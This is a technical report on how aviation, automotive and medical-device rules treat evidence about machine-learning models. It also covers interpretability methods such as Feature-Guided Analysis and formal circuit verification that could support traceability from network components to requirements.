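The draft from SAE and EUROCAE, ED-324/ARP6983, also follows the W shape. It defines a machine learning constituent as one or more models together with the data processing they need. Like EASA, the committee excludes learning in service and anything above Level C. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue also leaves out human factors, so it is unlikely to cover explanations for pilots in much detail.

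*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) sets out the draft's main steps. Developers use the system's requirements and operational design domain to define the constituent's domain, and then a dataset. They design a model to meet the constituent's requirements, refine it into one or more "ML Model Item Descriptions", and implement these on the target hardware.

The descriptions serve as low-level requirements in one respect, because programmers can write code from them and reviewers can trace the code back to them. EASA has a similar arrangement, in which the applicant describes the final model under LM-15 and engineers turn it into software under IMP-05, using the usual guidance.

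But the weights in a model description still come from the training program, so reviewers could trace every line of code to the description without learning which requirement any weight serves. The link between the description and the higher-level requirements depends on records of the data and training, and on test results.

The committee has postponed the standard several times. In 2024, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* expected a public version in the second quarter of 2025. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and by August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027. EASA has worried that the standard might come too late to support its own rules.

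### The FAA's position

The FAA is working from individual projects and has not written detailed rules for machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its 2024 roadmap, in which the FAA prefers to use existing safety processes wherever they are adequate. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and the FAA plans to approve only the fixed kind at first. The FAA also wants applicants to show that people can trace an AI system's decisions to requirements and can either understand or oversee them. A network that nobody understands could therefore meet the second condition if somebody supervises it.

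The Collins Aerospace system that suggests cruising altitudes is an early test of this approach. Collins chose it partly because the risk was low, since the system is at Level D and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The company described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, a document that records how the company may show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom (Cofer) works at Collins, present this as proof that existing processes can handle neural networks. That seems right for Level D, but Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so Collins did not have to solve the hardest part of the traceability problem.

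In meetings with industry, the FAA has also named six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence:

- **Precision:** how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data.
- **Behaviour:** what the model outputs, both inside and outside its operational design domain.
- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions.
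- **Level of confidence:** a statistical assessment of how good the output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data covers all valid input values.

An engineer could measure all six without looking inside the model. The FAA also defines unintended behaviour as the output for inputs outside the operational design domain. Under DO-178C, a function that no requirement covers is a problem wherever it operates. Under the FAA's definition, a pedestrian detector that relies on zebra crossings shows no unintended behaviour on ordinary city streets. If it misses someone in the middle of the block, the miss counts towards its expected error.

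### The case for behavioural evidence alone

A network can cause an accident only through its outputs, so if these are good enough across the whole operational design domain, it arguably does not matter how the network produced them. The committee behind ED-324 comes close to this position. The slides from SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The FAA's list of characteristics is consistent with this view.

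Other papers argue only for certifying systems whose failure would do little harm. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) accepts that machine learning is incompatible with detailed traceability and structural coverage, but argues that these systems could still enter service under the existing rules. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposes relying on continuous performance evaluation, good data management and resilience in varied conditions.

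Runtime protection and system architecture strengthen this case. Cima and colleagues propose a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs during flight, because they note that performance guarantees hold only for inputs like those the developers planned for. They also combine the network with conventional tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, so the system can tolerate a single missed detection. A designer can also give the final decision to a pilot, as Collins did, or compare two networks, as Dmitriev and colleagues did.

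The argument is strongest when the test data is a fair sample of the inputs the network will receive in service. A spurious concept would then cause errors at about the same rate in the tests as in service, and developers would see them in the results. If the errors were rare enough to accept, developers would have little reason to look for the cause.

But developers rarely know that their sample is fair, and EASA leaves much of that judgement to experts. If the tests fail to expose a detector that relies on stripes, the protections may not catch its mistakes later. An image of a man crossing an ordinary street in daylight looks familiar, so the monitor may accept it. Tracking cannot help if the detector misses him in every frame, and a second network trained on similar data may miss him too.

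According to Halldale, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses because people cannot understand or track how they reach their outputs. The association wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. Taken literally, this position would rule out most of the vision networks that EASA is preparing to approve, and the association does not show that understanding a network would prevent more accidents than testing it better. Behavioural evidence seems sufficient for advice that a pilot can easily ignore, but it is much less convincing for a Level C detector whose misses nobody would notice.

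### Objectives that a concept audit could support

The most direct route is to use LM-02 and LM-10 together. An applicant could include the concept list in the explainability requirements under LM-02. For a pedestrian detector, one requirement might be that the network represents heads, legs and wheelchairs. Another might be that its score stays almost the same when an auditor removes the reading along the "zebra crossing" direction. For LM-10, EASA suggests verifying the model against requirements that include those set under LM-02, so the audit would become part of formal verification. The audit could not replace the tests, because LM-10 concerns "the trained model behaviour".

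An audit could also improve the tests for LM-13. If the audit shows that the detector responds to stripes, engineers can test it on pedestrians away from crossings and on crossings without pedestrians. EASA wants adversarial cases like these, which engineers would not derive from the requirements. The evidence from these tests would still be behavioural.

The same finding would matter for DM-07. Under DM-07-3, applicants identify and remove unwanted bias in the data, and a spurious concept that strongly influences the answer suggests such bias. The audit might therefore reveal a gap that counting the images in each box had missed, particularly in the backgrounds that EASA says nobody can list completely.

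An unexpected concept could lead to a derived requirement. Suppose an auditor finds that the detector relies on shadows, a concept nobody had listed. If the team decides this is acceptable, it could write a data requirement under DA-04 for images with different shadows and images from overcast days. It would then pass this requirement to the safety assessment under DA-08 and validate it under DA-09. EASA doesn't require anyone to search for unexpected concepts, so this would happen only if the applicant chose to look.

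LM-11 and IMP-06 concern whether an audit's results remain valid after the network is retrained or converted. Under LM-11, developers study how training responds to changes in the data or in the random starting weights. They could repeat the audit on several trained versions to see whether each has learned the same concepts. Under IMP-06, they could list the links between concepts and components among the properties that conversion must preserve, and check those links again on the version that will fly.

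An audit could also be part of the explanation that engineers give to certifiers under the concept paper's provisions for development explainability. The certifier would then need a reason to trust the audit. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that an AI tool should be qualified if people rely on its output in a safety-related activity without independently verifying it. Qualification means showing that the tool is reliable enough for that use. This could apply to an audit that uses a model such as CLIP to determine what each component represents.

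## What road-vehicle and medical-device rules ask for

Aviation regulators give applicants a list of objectives to meet. Road-vehicle standards leave more of the reasoning to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has to build an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Medical-device makers send a file on each device to a regulator or an approved assessor, and regulators are still working out what that file should contain when the device uses AI.

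### Three standards for road vehicles

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different safety problems with a car's electronics. Suppose a car fails to brake for a man crossing the road. If a memory chip failed, or a programmer made a mistake in the braking code, ISO 26262 applies, because it covers faults. If everything worked as built but low sun dazzled the camera, ISO 21448 applies, because it covers hazards from a function that does not work well enough. If the pedestrian detector missed him because it had learned to look for zebra crossings, ISO 21448 may still apply, but the newest document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, has more specific guidance. All three are behind a paywall, although ISO publishes the introduction and contents pages of ISO/PAS 8800, and researchers have described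 much of the rest.

ISO 26262 is the closest of the three to DO-178C. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The rating sets an integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest (the reverse of aviation's order). Engineers must link every safety requirement to its source, to the lower-level requirement or piece of design that implements it, and to its verification. The manufacturer must also compile a "safety case", the standard's term for an assurance case.

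ISO 26262 requires developers to trace requirements only as far as software units, the smallest pieces of a program that engineers specify and test separately. The standard has no rules for tracing a requirement to something a network has learned, so it effectively doesn't cover evidence about a model's internals.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for weaknesses in a function and for the "triggering conditions", such as low sun, that turn a weakness into a hazard. They sort driving scenarios by whether each one is hazardous and whether it is known. They aim to make the known hazardous scenarios safer and to find the unknown ones. Before release, the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable.

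None of this requires a trace into the network, but a concept audit could reveal triggering conditions. For example, if a detector relies on the stripes of a crossing, a street without a crossing could be a triggering condition. ISO 21448 permits this kind of evidence but does not require it.

ISO/PAS 8800 tailors ISO 26262 to handle faults in an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to handle insufficient performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a 2025 case study of a model that estimates how much charge is left in a battery, explains that a data-preparation step that doesn't use AI stays under ISO 26262, even if it is part of the AI system. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the controller, but ISO 21448 doesn't, because the controller does not need to understand the traffic around the car.

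### A separate argument for each project

ISO/PAS 8800 gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project. ISO considers it "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. One clause covers the categories of evidence, another covers how to combine numerical targets with qualitative arguments, and an annex contains an example argument.

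The argument must start from requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers derive them from the function's requirements, safety requirements passed down from the wider system, the range of possible inputs, general safety properties, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. The paper describes traceability as a main emphasis of the life cycle. Traceability links can connect a requirement to its sources, data and test results, much as EASA's objectives do.

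*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 starts from a target failure rate for the neural network and assumes somebody has already done the difficult calculation behind it. Suppose a carmaker accepts one collision with a pedestrian per 100 million kilometres, and its cars meet someone in their path once every 100 kilometres. The whole system may then fail in only one of a million encounters. If radar catches 99% of the people that the camera network misses, the network may miss one person in 10,000. The paper points out that such targets are not available for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves in some conditions but need a person to take over on request.

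Even a precise target does not give an auditor a concept list, which experts would still have to write.

Some of the annexes do concern the inside of a model. One covers how to identify software units in systems based on neural networks, which is the point where the ISO 26262 chain stops. If a unit is a whole network or a layer, engineers can end the trace there but still will not know what the weights do. Another annex lists measures for designing and developing AI systems. In ISO's draft of August 2024, its headings included "Verifying feature selection", "Attention or saliency maps" and "Interpretable latent features". A latent feature is something a network represents internally, so the last heading is close to the subject of a concept audit.

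These annexes are informative, so a manufacturer can conform to the document without following them. ISO/PAS 8800 permits evidence about internals and encourages it more than the older standards do, but does not require it. A concept audit probably fits best in the analysis of causes, for which ISO proposes a causal model that traces weak performance to its sources and derives safety requirements from them. For example, an audit might show that a detector misses some pedestrians because it relies on stripes, which is a cause engineers can act on.

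The document may also change soon, because ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines hazards such as delayed steering and finds that the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for vehicles that use large language models. It also raises the question of what duties a company has when it deploys a model without access to its internals. A carmaker in that position could test the model's answers but could not carry out a concept audit.

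### The six stages of AMLAS

A manufacturer that wants more detailed instructions can use AMLAS, a free method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage has a set of activities and an argument pattern, which is a template with gaps for the project's own claims and evidence. The templates use Goal Structuring Notation, which shows claims, reasoning and evidence as linked boxes. As *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) explains, developers fill in the templates with the results of each activity, so they build the assurance case as they develop the network.

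Hawkins and colleagues do not include a concept audit, but there are several places where developers could add one.

| Stage | What developers do | Where a concept check could enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Describe the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements that the network must help to meet | No check yet, but the scope determines which concepts could matter |
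| 2. Safety requirements | Turn these into requirements for the network and justify them | Write the concept list and have experts validate it |
| 3. Data management | Specify, collect and check the data | Make sure valid and spurious concepts also appear separately, such as pedestrians without crossings |
| 4. Model learning | Train and compare models, and record the reasons for design choices | Compare the concepts that different versions rely on |
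| 5. Model verification | Test the chosen model on data kept from its developers, or prove properties of it | Audit the final network against the list |
| 6. Model deployment | Integrate the model, test the whole system and plan for errors in use | Repeat the audit after converting the network for the car's hardware |

Stages 2 and 5 matter most. In Stage 2, Hawkins and colleagues concentrate on performance and robustness requirements, but they allow others, including interpretability, if developers can link them to safety. That link is easy to make for the pedestrian detector, so developers could set the same limit on the influence of zebra crossings that an aviation applicant could set under LM-02. In Stage 5, they would measure that influence and attach the result to the claim.

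As in aviation, the audit adds most when the test data has few pedestrians away from crossings. An assurance case should make clear how well the tests cover such cases, since a reviewer could otherwise mistake an impressive set of concept maps for evidence that the network performs well. (Researchers have since built an assurance case around a traffic-sign classifier's concepts and a safety argument for pedestrian detection.)

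*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and for not mapping its ideas to the ISO standards. The second criticism is a little unfair in the case of ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published more than three years after AMLAS. But a carmaker that uses both AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 still has to work out how they fit together. AMLAS also applies outside the car industry, and NHS Digital, which ran technology for England's health service, published *Healthcare supplementary guidance* for using it in medicine.

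### Traceability in medical-device software

The main international standard for medical-device software is IEC 62304, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2006 and amended in 2015. It sorts software into three classes, from A, where a failure cannot lead to unacceptable harm, to C, where a failure could cause death or serious injury. As in aviation, the stricter classes need more documentation. For Class C, manufacturers must write a design for each software unit that is detailed enough to implement correctly. This raises the same problem for a neural network as aviation's low-level requirements do.

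IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to trace software requirements to the tests that check them and to the requirements of the whole device. Manufacturers must also trace each hazardous situation to the part of the software that could contribute to it, then to the specific cause, the measure that controls the risk, and the verification of that measure.

A concept audit could help with the hazard trace. Suppose a classifier predicts whether a mole is likely to be a melanoma, and doctors put a ruler next to the suspicious moles in most of the training photographs. The hazardous situation is that the classifier labels a melanoma as harmless, and the part of the software responsible is the network. Without an audit, the manufacturer might be able to list the specific cause only as "incorrect classification", which repeats the hazard. An audit could let the manufacturer write "relies on the presence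 of a ruler" instead, then crop the rulers out of the photographs, retrain the network and test whether the error is gone.

The standard does not require manufacturers to look inside a network for the cause. It has no specific provisions for trained models, so it permits this evidence but gives no guidance on what would make it good enough.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has written more specific advice, but it is not final. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which the FDA released in January 2025, is still labeled "Not for implementation". The FDA put the final version on its B-list for fiscal year 2026, which covers documents it will publish if resources allow. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is now on the list of top priorities for fiscal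 2027, which ends in September 2027. It will contain recommendations, not binding rules, but manufacturers have reason to follow them because the FDA reviews their devices.

The draft covers what a manufacturer should send the FDA before selling a device, and how it should manage the device afterwards. For validation, the manufacturer should test the model on data that is independent of the training data and represents the patients who will use the device. It should also report results for relevant groups of patients and check that users can operate the device correctly. (The FDA's use of "validation" includes measuring performance on a test set, so it is broader than the aviation meaning.)

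The draft's guidance on transparency mainly covers what users need to know, such as the device's purpose, inputs, performance and limitations. It includes an example model card, a short summary of this information. The FDA also expects a description of the model itself. *AI as health care*, a commentary on the guidance, says developers should explain the model's architecture clearly, address bias early and monitor performance after release.

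As in aviation, a description of the architecture would not show what the network has learned, such as a reliance on rulers in the photographs. Breaking down the results by age or skin tone might not reveal that reliance either, because every group's photographs could contain rulers. Under the draft, a manufacturer may submit a concept audit as additional evidence but does not have to.

A related FDA document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final. It lets a manufacturer describe future changes to a model in its original submission, along with how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. Concept audits could be useful here, because retraining can change what a network relies on even if its overall accuracy stays the same. A manufacturer could promise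 to repeat the audit after each retraining and to withhold any version that has started to use a listed spurious concept.

The FDA is preparing separate advice on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

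### The EU AI Act

Unlike the standards and the FDA's guidance, the EU AI Act is binding law, but how it applies varies by industry. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but kept its two lists of product laws. The Act's duties for high-risk systems apply directly to products on one list, which includes medical devices. Cars and aircraft are on the other list, so most of these duties will apply to them only when the EU writes corresponding requirements into vehicle and aviation law.

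A medical AI system is high-risk if it is itself a device, or performs a safety function in one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that device. This would normally include a melanoma classifier. Its manufacturer would have several duties that bear on evidence about the model:

- **Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV):** Before selling the system, the manufacturer must write documentation that shows it complies with the Act. This includes the system's general logic, the main design choices, the data, and the test methods and results.
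- **Transparency (Article 13):** Hospitals and other users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy and known limitations and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output.
- **Accuracy (Article 15):** The system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout its life. The manufacturer must state the accuracy and how it measured it in the instructions.

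The Act also mentions traceability, but in Article 12 this means automatic logs of what the system does in use. A log can show which photograph the classifier received on a particular day and the output it gave, but it does not link a requirement to anything inside the network.

Article 15 concerns behaviour, and a manufacturer can comply with it through testing. Article 13 comes closer to the model's internals, but the words "where applicable" mean that a system without an explanation feature does not automatically break the rule. Annex IV goes furthest, because the documentation must cover "the relevance of the different parameters". It is more workable to read this as requiring the manufacturer to explain what most influences the result than to read it literally, which could include the weights, because nobody can explain the relevance of millions of weights one by one. A concept audit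 would be a good way to explain the main influences, but a list of the input variables and design settings might also be enough.

The Act permits evidence about a model's internals and, in limited cases, can require the manufacturer to let an assessor gather it. Under Annex VII, a notified body (an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products) can request access to the trained model and its parameters, but only if this is necessary and all other reasonable ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. The European Union kept this power for medical devices when it amended the Act. A notified body could therefore carry out or commission its own concept audit in a difficult case.

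The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives as one reason for the rules that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. But a manufacturer could probably comply without finding this out, as long as its documentation is complete and its tests are convincing.

Under the amended Act, the duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. A device on the market before the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, which could reduce the duties for medical devices.

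The EU postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only the standard on quality management and were still developing the rest. A manufacturer that follows such a standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law. The unfinished standards will therefore strongly influence whether test results alone can show that a network is accurate and robust, or whether assessors also expect evidence of what it has learned.

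## An aircraft taxiing network: rules that link neurons to features

In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023), Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues linked neurons to features in TaxiNet, a network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a runway. Cheng and colleagues had proposed such links six years earlier. The features, such as "centre line present", are what a concept audit calls concepts. The team, which included researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, suggested that the features "can serve as a link to high-level requirements".

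TaxiNet receives a camera image and outputs two numbers, which *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes as the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to the line. A controller uses both to steer. Domain experts told Gopinath and colleagues that the distance output must be within one metre of the true value and the angle output within five degrees. The average errors on test images were 0.37 metres and 1.6 degrees.

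### From activations to a rule

The analysis starts with people writing a list of features. With help from domain experts, the team chose ten, including shadows, skid marks, weather and the aircraft's position. They then labelled 450 images by hand. The labelling alone revealed gaps in the data, because every image showed a cloudy day with good visibility.

Next, they ran half of the labelled images through the network and recorded the activations of the 160 neurons in its last three hidden layers. For each feature, a program fitted a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about individual activations. The program picked the neuron and activation threshold that best separated the images with the feature from those without it, then split each of the two resulting groups the same way.

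Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, a replication study with the same main title, give an example of such a tree. The first question is whether the activation of neuron 15 in layer 2 is at most 0.68. If it is, the next question is whether the activation of neuron 9 is at most 0.34. In the example, 212 training images pass both tests, and all of them show the feature. This path through the tree becomes a rule:

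(N₂,₁₅ ≤ 0.68) and (N₂,₉ ≤ 0.34) ⇒ feature present

Another path in the same tree leads to 66 training images that show the feature and 3 that do not. The method discards this path because it keeps only those whose training images either all show the feature or all lack it. Of the remaining paths, the replication reports the one that covers the most images with the feature.

A rule that makes no mistakes on the training images can still make them on new ones, so the researchers measured precision and recall on images they had held back:

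precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of images that satisfy the rule and show the feature. FP is the number that satisfy the rule but don't show the feature, and FN is the number that show the feature but don't satisfy the rule. If 100 images show a shadow, and 69 of them and no other images satisfy the rule, its precision is 100% and its recall is 69%.

For a trace link, precision measures whether the link is correct. A rule with low precision is like a function labelled with the wrong requirement number. Recall measures how much of the feature the link covers. If recall is low, the network either does not represent the feature in many images or represents it through other activation patterns that nobody has traced.

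### Results for TaxiNet and a street-scene detector

Gopinath and colleagues reported rules for 12 values of five features, which the replication counts as 12 features. Average precision was about 77% and average recall about 62%, but individual results varied very widely.

| What the rule detects | Conditions in the rule | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line present | 4 | 93% | 100% |
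| Centre line absent | 2 | 100% | 12% |
| Shadow present | 3 | 100% | 69% |
| Aircraft to the left | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| Aircraft on the line | 6 | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| No skid marks | 2 | 0% | 0% |

The best rules are short enough for an engineer to read, and heatmaps for the centre-line, shadow and skid-mark rules highlighted the right parts of the image. The rules were also useful for debugging. TaxiNet made larger errors on images with shadows or dark skid marks, so developers could use the rules to find more such images and retrain the network.

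The rule for "no skid marks" did not correctly identify any test images. Formica and colleagues blame a shortage of data, since only five training images satisfied the rule. The rule for "aircraft on the line" is more worrying because the system's purpose is to keep the aircraft on the line. In about 86% of the images that satisfy that rule, the aircraft is off the line.

Low recall also matters if the rules are used to protect the aircraft in operation. Gopinath and colleagues suggest making a visible centre line part of the operational design domain and using a monitor that either accepts only images that satisfy the "present" rule or rejects those that satisfy the "absent" rule. These options differ greatly, since a monitor that relied on the "absent" rule would let through 88 of every 100 images without a centre line.

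The second case study used YOLOv4-Tiny, a small network that detects objects such as cars and pedestrians. The researchers took 4,000 street images from a public dataset, fitted the trees on half of them and tested the rules on the rest. The eight rules, which cover the presence and absence of four features, had an average precision of 74% and an average recall of 32%. The rule for "pedestrian present" had 25 conditions, a precision of 70% and a recall of 35%, so it missed about two-thirds of the images with pedestrians.

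A likely reason for the lower precision is the layer's size. It has 798,720 neurons, and the program chose among them using only 2,000 images. With so many neurons, some will separate the training images well by chance, and rules based on them will fail on new images.

### Proving a rule with Prophecy

Feature-Guided Analysis builds on Prophecy, a public tool that Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman describe in *Prophecy* (2025). Prophecy normally fits its trees to the network's own output instead of human labels. A typical rule is that a digit classifier will output "5" if certain neurons are active and others are not. Both halves of this rule concern numbers that the network calculates, so a solver can try to prove it by searching for an input that satisfies the conditions but produces a different output. To make the search easier, Prophecy limits it to the range of pixel values and activations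 among the training images that satisfy the rule.

In one test, the solver proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. But the rule describes a layer of ten neurons, apparently the network's scores for the ten digits, so little computation remains between that layer and the answer. A rule for the digit 2 used an earlier layer of 32 neurons. After 20 minutes, the solver had ruled out six of the nine possible wrong answers and timed out on the other three.

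A solver cannot prove a rule about a centre line in this way, because "centre line present", like "pedestrian on the road", has no formula over pixels. The 2023 paper proposes replacing the feature in a requirement with the neuron conditions that represent it. Suppose a requirement reads: "If the aircraft is left of the centre line, the network shall not report that it is to the right." An engineer could replace the first half with the three conditions in the "aircraft to the left" rule and use a solver to try to prove that the second half follows. The proof would need to cover only the last few layers of the network.

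Such a proof would strongly link the component to the decision, but it would not apply to the quarter of images with the aircraft to the left that do not satisfy the rule. Gopinath and colleagues left such proofs for future work.

Without a proof of this kind, a feature rule does not link the component to the decision. According to the paper on Prophecy, similar methods also need a separate step, such as an intervention, to establish this link.

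Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on a large version of CLIP, the vision-language model. They recorded 263,168 activations for each of 497 pictures of cars and trucks, and looked for rules that predict when CLIP classifies a picture correctly. The main rule for correct answers had a test precision of 67% and a recall of 69%, which they regard as showing potential. But the published percentages imply that the test set contained 100 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones. A rule that picked images at random would therefore also have a precision of about 67%. (Members of the group have separately proposed using a vision-language model to interpret other networks.)

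### The replication on digits and lymphoma images

Formica and colleagues wanted to repeat the original experiments but could not. The TaxiNet data belonged to Boeing and was not public. The street images were public, but the original team had not said which 4,000 it used, and it had not shared its retrained detector or training settings. The code for Feature-Guided Analysis was not available either, so the replication team wrote its own version by adapting Prophecy. A certifying authority could require an applicant to share all of this, but other researchers cannot check the TaxiNet results.

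The replication used two other sets of images. MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits. The lymphoma set contains 374 microscope images showing three types of cancer, and the team cut these images into hundreds of thousands of small patches. The table compares the replication's average test results with the original ones.

| Images | Features | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (2023) | 12 | 77% | 62% |
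| YOLOv4-Tiny (2023) | 8 | 74% | 32% |
| Handwritten digits (2025) | 14 | 99.6% | 60% |
| Lymphoma patches (2025) | 6 | 99.4% | 46% |

Formica and colleagues conclude that the method is mature enough for wider practical use. The higher precision supports this less than it seems to, because the features were much easier. Ten of the digit features are the digits 0 to 9, which are the network's outputs. The other four are groups of digits, such as 1, 4 and 7 for "line". The lymphoma features are the three cancer types and pairs of them, and the patch labels came from the high-confidence predictions of a published lymphoma network.

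A network that classifies digits well must separate them in its last layers, so a tree should find them easily. Six of the ten single-digit rules begin with a condition on what appears to be the network's own score for that digit. The rule for 5, for example, first requires neuron 5 in the last layer to exceed 6.68, which is close to saying that the image shows a 5 if the network classifies it as a 5. TaxiNet's designers never trained it to report shadows, so finding a shadow in its activations is a more impressive result than finding a digit, and a better model for a concept audit.

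In the replication, the rules' precision stayed above 97% on average across different networks, but their recall varied widely. For digits, average recall was 60%, 76% and 82% on three network designs. For the same lymphoma network trained on five different selections of the data, average recall ranged from 67% to 90%. A developer who retrains a network therefore cannot assume that an earlier trace still covers as much.

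The team also tried all 375 groups of two, three or four digits. Some of the best rules were for groups that people would not think of as similar, such as 1 and 6, while the rules for "circle" (0, 6, 8 and 9) were much worse. This is a problem for anyone who writes a concept list from a requirement, because the network may group the images differently.

### What 60% recall leaves untraced

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 images that show a particular digit. With average recall, the rule for that digit covers about 600 of them. The network in the main digit experiment misclassified at most 4% of images, so it would probably recognise about 960, and the rule would not explain roughly 360 of those correct answers. Recall for "line" was only 29%, so its rule would miss about 710 of every 1,000 images with that feature.

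The equivalent in ordinary software would be a function marked REQ_123 that switches on the low-fuel warning on 60 flights out of 100, while unknown code switches it on for the other 40. The warning works, but no reviewer would accept the trace as complete. The unknown code might be a sensible backup, or it might respond to something that tends to occur when fuel is low, rather than to the fuel level itself.

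The images a rule doesn't cover are also unlikely to be a random sample. The largest group in a decision tree probably contains the most typical examples, while unusual ones are scattered across smaller groups. If so, a pedestrian rule with 60% recall would tend to cover people walking upright in good light and miss those who are crouching or partly hidden. These are the cases where an auditor most needs to know what the network relies on.

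The method checks only for features on the list and would miss any unexpected concept, so higher recall would not help trace components back to requirements.

### Joining rules into ensembles

A decision tree usually contains several valid rules for the same feature, and the original method reports only one of them. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, join them with "or", so the feature counts as present if an image satisfies any rule in the group. Each image follows only one path through the tree, so no image can satisfy two of the rules. The recall of the ensemble E is therefore the sum of the recalls of its rules:

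recall(E) = recall(R₁) + recall(R₂) + … + recall(Rₙ)

In one example, 4,000 images show the feature. The first rule correctly identifies 2,900 of them (72.5% recall) and the second identifies the other 1,100 (27.5%), so together they reach 100% recall. The two rules also pick out 31 and 221 images without the feature, respectively, so precision falls from 98.9% for the first rule alone to about 94% for the pair.

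The real loss of precision was smaller. The table shows the average test results for ensembles of up to ten rules.

| Network | Recall, one rule | Recall, ensemble | Precision, one rule | Precision, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (dense layers of 128 and 10 neurons) | 59.6% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Lymphoma, first network | 53.9% | 84.7% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Lymphoma, second network | 88.8% | 98.7% | 99.6% | 98.2% |

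This is a real improvement, and it suggests that reporting only one rule caused much of the missing recall. But a single rule for the digit network has about 20 conditions on average, while an ensemble needs about 780 conditions to cover 95% of the training images with a feature. Each ensemble uses only one layer, which has at most 128 neurons, so the average neuron would appear in at least six conditions. An engineer could not read a rule that long and judge whether it makes sense. The ensemble is effectively a second classifier that takes the network's activations as input, and the developer has to justify trusting it.

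Formica and colleagues did not test ensembles on TaxiNet or YOLOv4-Tiny, where ensembles would probably work less well. The digit trees were trained on 60,000 images, so even the tenth-best rule could rest on many examples. The TaxiNet trees were trained on only 225, so lower-ranked rules could be unreliable, like the rule for "no skid marks", which rested on five examples.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

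Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, approach the problem from the decision instead of the feature. They look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that gives nearly the same output as the whole network when everything else is switched off. Other researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues prove that it also works for every input in a small neighbourhood around each sample:

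|f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in which each pixel is within ε of its value in x

Here f is the full network, f_C is the circuit, x is a sample image and δ is the largest difference between their outputs that the researchers will accept. To prove that the difference stays within δ, they place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verification program to bound the difference. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. It leaves a component out only if the program can still prove the bound.

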